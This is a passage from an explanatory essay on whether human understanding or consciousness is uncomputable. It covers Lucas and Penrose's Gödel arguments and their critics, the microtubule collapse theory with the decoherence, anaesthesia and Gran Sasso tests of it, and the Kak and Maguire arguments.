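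Human beings also have limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. The example shows that being unable to assert a truth about oneself isn't evidence of being a machine, though it leaves open whether Lucas is one.

### A system that people can't recognise as themselves

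Even if human reasoning is sound and computable, people might not be able to recognise the system that carries it out. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that this system could be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. But Chalmers points out that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. It wouldn't have a list of axioms to check one by one, so people could use it without being able to see that it was sound.

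Stapp argues that the gap in Penrose's argument is the assumption that one program, A, covers every case. Each thing mathematicians know might come from *some* computation even if no single rule leads from any solvable problem to its solution. Such a rule is less strange than Stapp suggests when he calls the idea "mind-boggling". A program that lists every possible derivation from a set of axioms will eventually reach a proof of anything those axioms can prove, though usually far too late to be useful. And if mathematicians' brains are computable, a program that simulates them working on each question is a rule of the kind Penrose needs.

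Stapp's point about step 5 is better. The rules that govern a brain work at the level of atoms, and nobody knows them the way mathematicians know their axioms. A person can therefore conclude that the brain's program fails for *some* number *k*, but can't tell which number. That is much weaker than knowing the particular truth the program misses, and Penrose hasn't shown that a computable brain couldn't reach the weaker conclusion.

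Penrose finds it implausible that mathematicians unknowingly follow an algorithm they couldn't understand. The algorithm would have to handle problems beyond standard set theory, and natural selection would not have favored it. He thinks evolution gave people a general capacity for understanding instead. Aaronson reports that at a 2016 symposium Penrose proposed relying on this argument instead of Gödel's theorem. Aaronson replied that claims that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. The argument is also not enough by itself, because a general capacity for understanding might be computational. In 1996 Penrose used Gödel's theorem to rule that out.

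He also argues that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to work out a formal system for its reasoning. But they might still be unable to tell that the system was sound. A programmer can know every line of the code that trains a neural network without having proof that the network will never make a mistake.

Penrose wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily and sound as intelligent as the robot in his own book. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. This is evidence against the informal idea that finding deep proofs takes something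 non-computational, although De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs give people no insight. Alpöge's proof has no bearing on the Gödel step, because Lucas and Penrose claim that people can see beyond any formal system, and a computer-checked proof stays within one.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's 1994 book contains another argument, which only requires mathematicians to suppose that F captures all their methods, rather than to examine F and see that it is sound.

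1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F", the larger system F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true if I am F, and that is the kind of conclusion F′ should be able to reach.
5. So I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

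Chalmers considers this much better than the first argument, but he thinks it is wrong about which assumption to reject. Someone who is certain of being sound, meaning that they never believe anything false, can reason about the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". Believing it would make it false, so they conclude that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so they have proved it and therefore believe it, which is a contradiction. This contradiction arises whether or not the person is a computer. Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound, but we can't know it with complete certainty.

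Penrose replies that a being can be certain of its own soundness without contradiction if that certainty covers only claims that a particular computation never stops, because "I do not believe this sentence" isn't such a claim. This answers Chalmers's paradox, but logicians have found other problems with the notions of truth and knowledge that Penrose's argument uses. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, thinks the argument needs an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a natural formal system for the argument and proves that the argument is invalid there. The system can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward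 way, though it describes one in which Penrose's broader strategy succeeds. So whether the argument works depends on which theory of truth one adopts, and it is far from proving that brains do more than compute.

### Uncomputable collapse in microtubules

Penrose thinks brains are physical, so if human understanding is uncomputable, some law of physics must be too. He looks for that law in a gap in quantum theory. The Schrödinger equation describes how a combination of states, or *superposition*, changes between measurements, but a measurement gives only one result. Physicists call the change from a superposition to a single result *collapse*, and they disagree about whether it is a real physical event.

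Penrose thinks it is real and that it happens without any observer. If an object is in two places at once, each possibility curves space and time differently, and he argues that such a combination is unstable. It lasts for roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ is a gravitational energy that measures how different the two arrangements of matter are. The heavier the object and the further apart the possibilities, the sooner the collapse.

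Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed this into a theory of consciousness called *orchestrated objective reduction*. It concerns *microtubules*, which are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. According to the theory, many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition of different shapes. When enough mass is involved, the superposition collapses and one pattern of shapes remains. That pattern could change the strength of connections between neurons, probably across thousands of neurons at once.

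Penrose says the uncomputable part is which pattern nature selects, not when it does so. He also admits the new law is undiscovered and that his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable are far from conclusive. In similar models by other physicists, collapse is simply random. Chalmers adds that it is no easier to see why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

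The missing law would have to do more than solve the halting problem, because Gödel's reasoning also applies to a machine with a device that solves it. Penrose accepts that the law can't be equivalent to such a machine, or to any of a long series of more powerful ones. This makes the argument from Gödel look less trustworthy, since it counts against almost any definite procedure, computable or not. We would expect that if the argument's mistake were to assume that people know their own reasoning is sound.

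### What the experiments have tested

Contact with the surroundings usually destroys a superposition, a process called *decoherence*. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain's processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. Their corrected figure was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested ways the cell might extend it. Hameroff and Penrose have linked conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second. Each cycle lasts about 25 thousandths of a second, at least 250 times as long as the corrected figure. For a collapse to take that long, $E_G$ would have to be about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so the superposition would need extremely good shielding.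 These are calculations, not measurements, and they concern only whether the superpositions could last.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. They injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, or the same fluid without the drug. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, and the researchers timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn itself back over. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a difference of nearly two standard deviations.

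This suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. It doesn't show that quantum states are involved. Microtubules also give neurons their shape and help transport materials along them, so a drug that stabilises microtubules could affect anaesthesia by ordinary chemical means.

Physicists have tested for gravity-related wave function collapse in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under about 1,400 metres of rock in Italy. In the simplest model, each collapse gives particles a slight random push, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation with a shielded germanium detector (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). The model predicts less radiation the more widely the mass of each atomic nucleus is spread out. It implies a spread of about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in germanium, but the detector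 picked up so little radiation that the spread would have to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

That rules out the simplest model. Penrose's proposal could survive if collapse gives off no radiation, but someone would have to work out that version in detail. The result is about whether and how gravity causes collapse, and involves neither microtubules nor consciousness. A positive result wouldn't have supported uncomputability either, because collapse in this model is random and its probabilities are computable.

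None of these studies tests whether the selection of physical outcomes is uncomputable, and Penrose agrees that no direct experiment could. Like Deutsch, he thinks physicists could come to trust an uncomputable theory because its other predictions succeed. But that requires a theory with definite predictions, and no one has yet formulated the law that would determine which pattern of tubulin shapes occurs.

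### Two other direct arguments

In *The Limits to Machine Consciousness*, Kak (2017) uses the halting problem, rather than Gödel's theorem, to argue that consciousness is not computable. Kak informally defines consciousness as a state that makes the mind's processes halt and registers their contents. People can enter this state at almost any time, whatever they were doing before, but Kak argues that no computation can halt on arbitrary input. Here Kak confuses stopping a program, which a timer connected to the computer's power supply can do, with determining whether the program would ever stop by itself.

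*Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) offers a proof that starts from the claim, central to integrated information theory, that a conscious system must be integrated. In the paper's example, when a woman smells chocolate, the new memory mixes with all her others, so a surgeon couldn't remove it without disturbing the rest. A video camera stores its recordings separately, so anyone can delete yesterday's and keep today's.

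They assume that this mixing is *lossless*, meaning that different inputs always give different results, so no information is lost. Let *m* be the process that turns an input *z*, such as a stimulus together with existing memories, into a brain state *m(z)*. Integration is complete if knowing *m(z)* doesn't help describe *m(z′)*, even when *z′* is almost the same as *z*. A short proof shows that no program can integrate information both losslessly and completely.

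1. Suppose that a program computes *m*. Choose a long random string of 0s and 1s as *z*, and let *z′* be the same string with its first digit changed.
2. Given only *m(z)*, one can try every possible string until *m* turns one of them into *m(z)*. That string must be *z*, because no two inputs give the same result.
3. Change the first digit to get *z′*, and apply *m* to get *m(z′)*.
4. These instructions are short however long *z* is, so *m(z)* is a great help in describing *m(z′)*. The integration was not complete.

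The proof is valid, but its definition of integration leaves out how long the search takes. A string of 1,000 binary digits has about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. Modern ciphers are lossless and computable, and changing one digit of the message changes about half the digits of the result. Nobody can feasibly undo them without the key. So a surgeon's inability to edit Amy's memories would not be evidence that her brain does anything uncomputable, because an ordinary program can, in practice, scramble information just as thoroughly.

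The assumption that integration loses no information is also doubtful. Maguire and colleagues defend it by arguing that memories would otherwise gradually decay, but memories do decay, and people often misremember events without noticing. If two different experiences can leave the same brain state, the search in step 2 may find the wrong one, and the proof fails. Complete integration is just as doubtful. Maguire and colleagues themselves mention that damage to one area of the cortex can impair the experience of colour while damage elsewhere impairs the perception of shape, which is hard to explain if everything in the brain depends on everything else.

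They conclude that we must give up either truly unified consciousness or the idea that a computer could model the brain. But they add that Amy's brain obeys the laws of physics and that any lossless change in it should in theory be reversible. The unity may therefore reflect the limits of whoever is trying to separate her mind into parts. If so, calling someone conscious partly means admitting that we can't break their behaviour into separate pieces, and the brain may still be computable.
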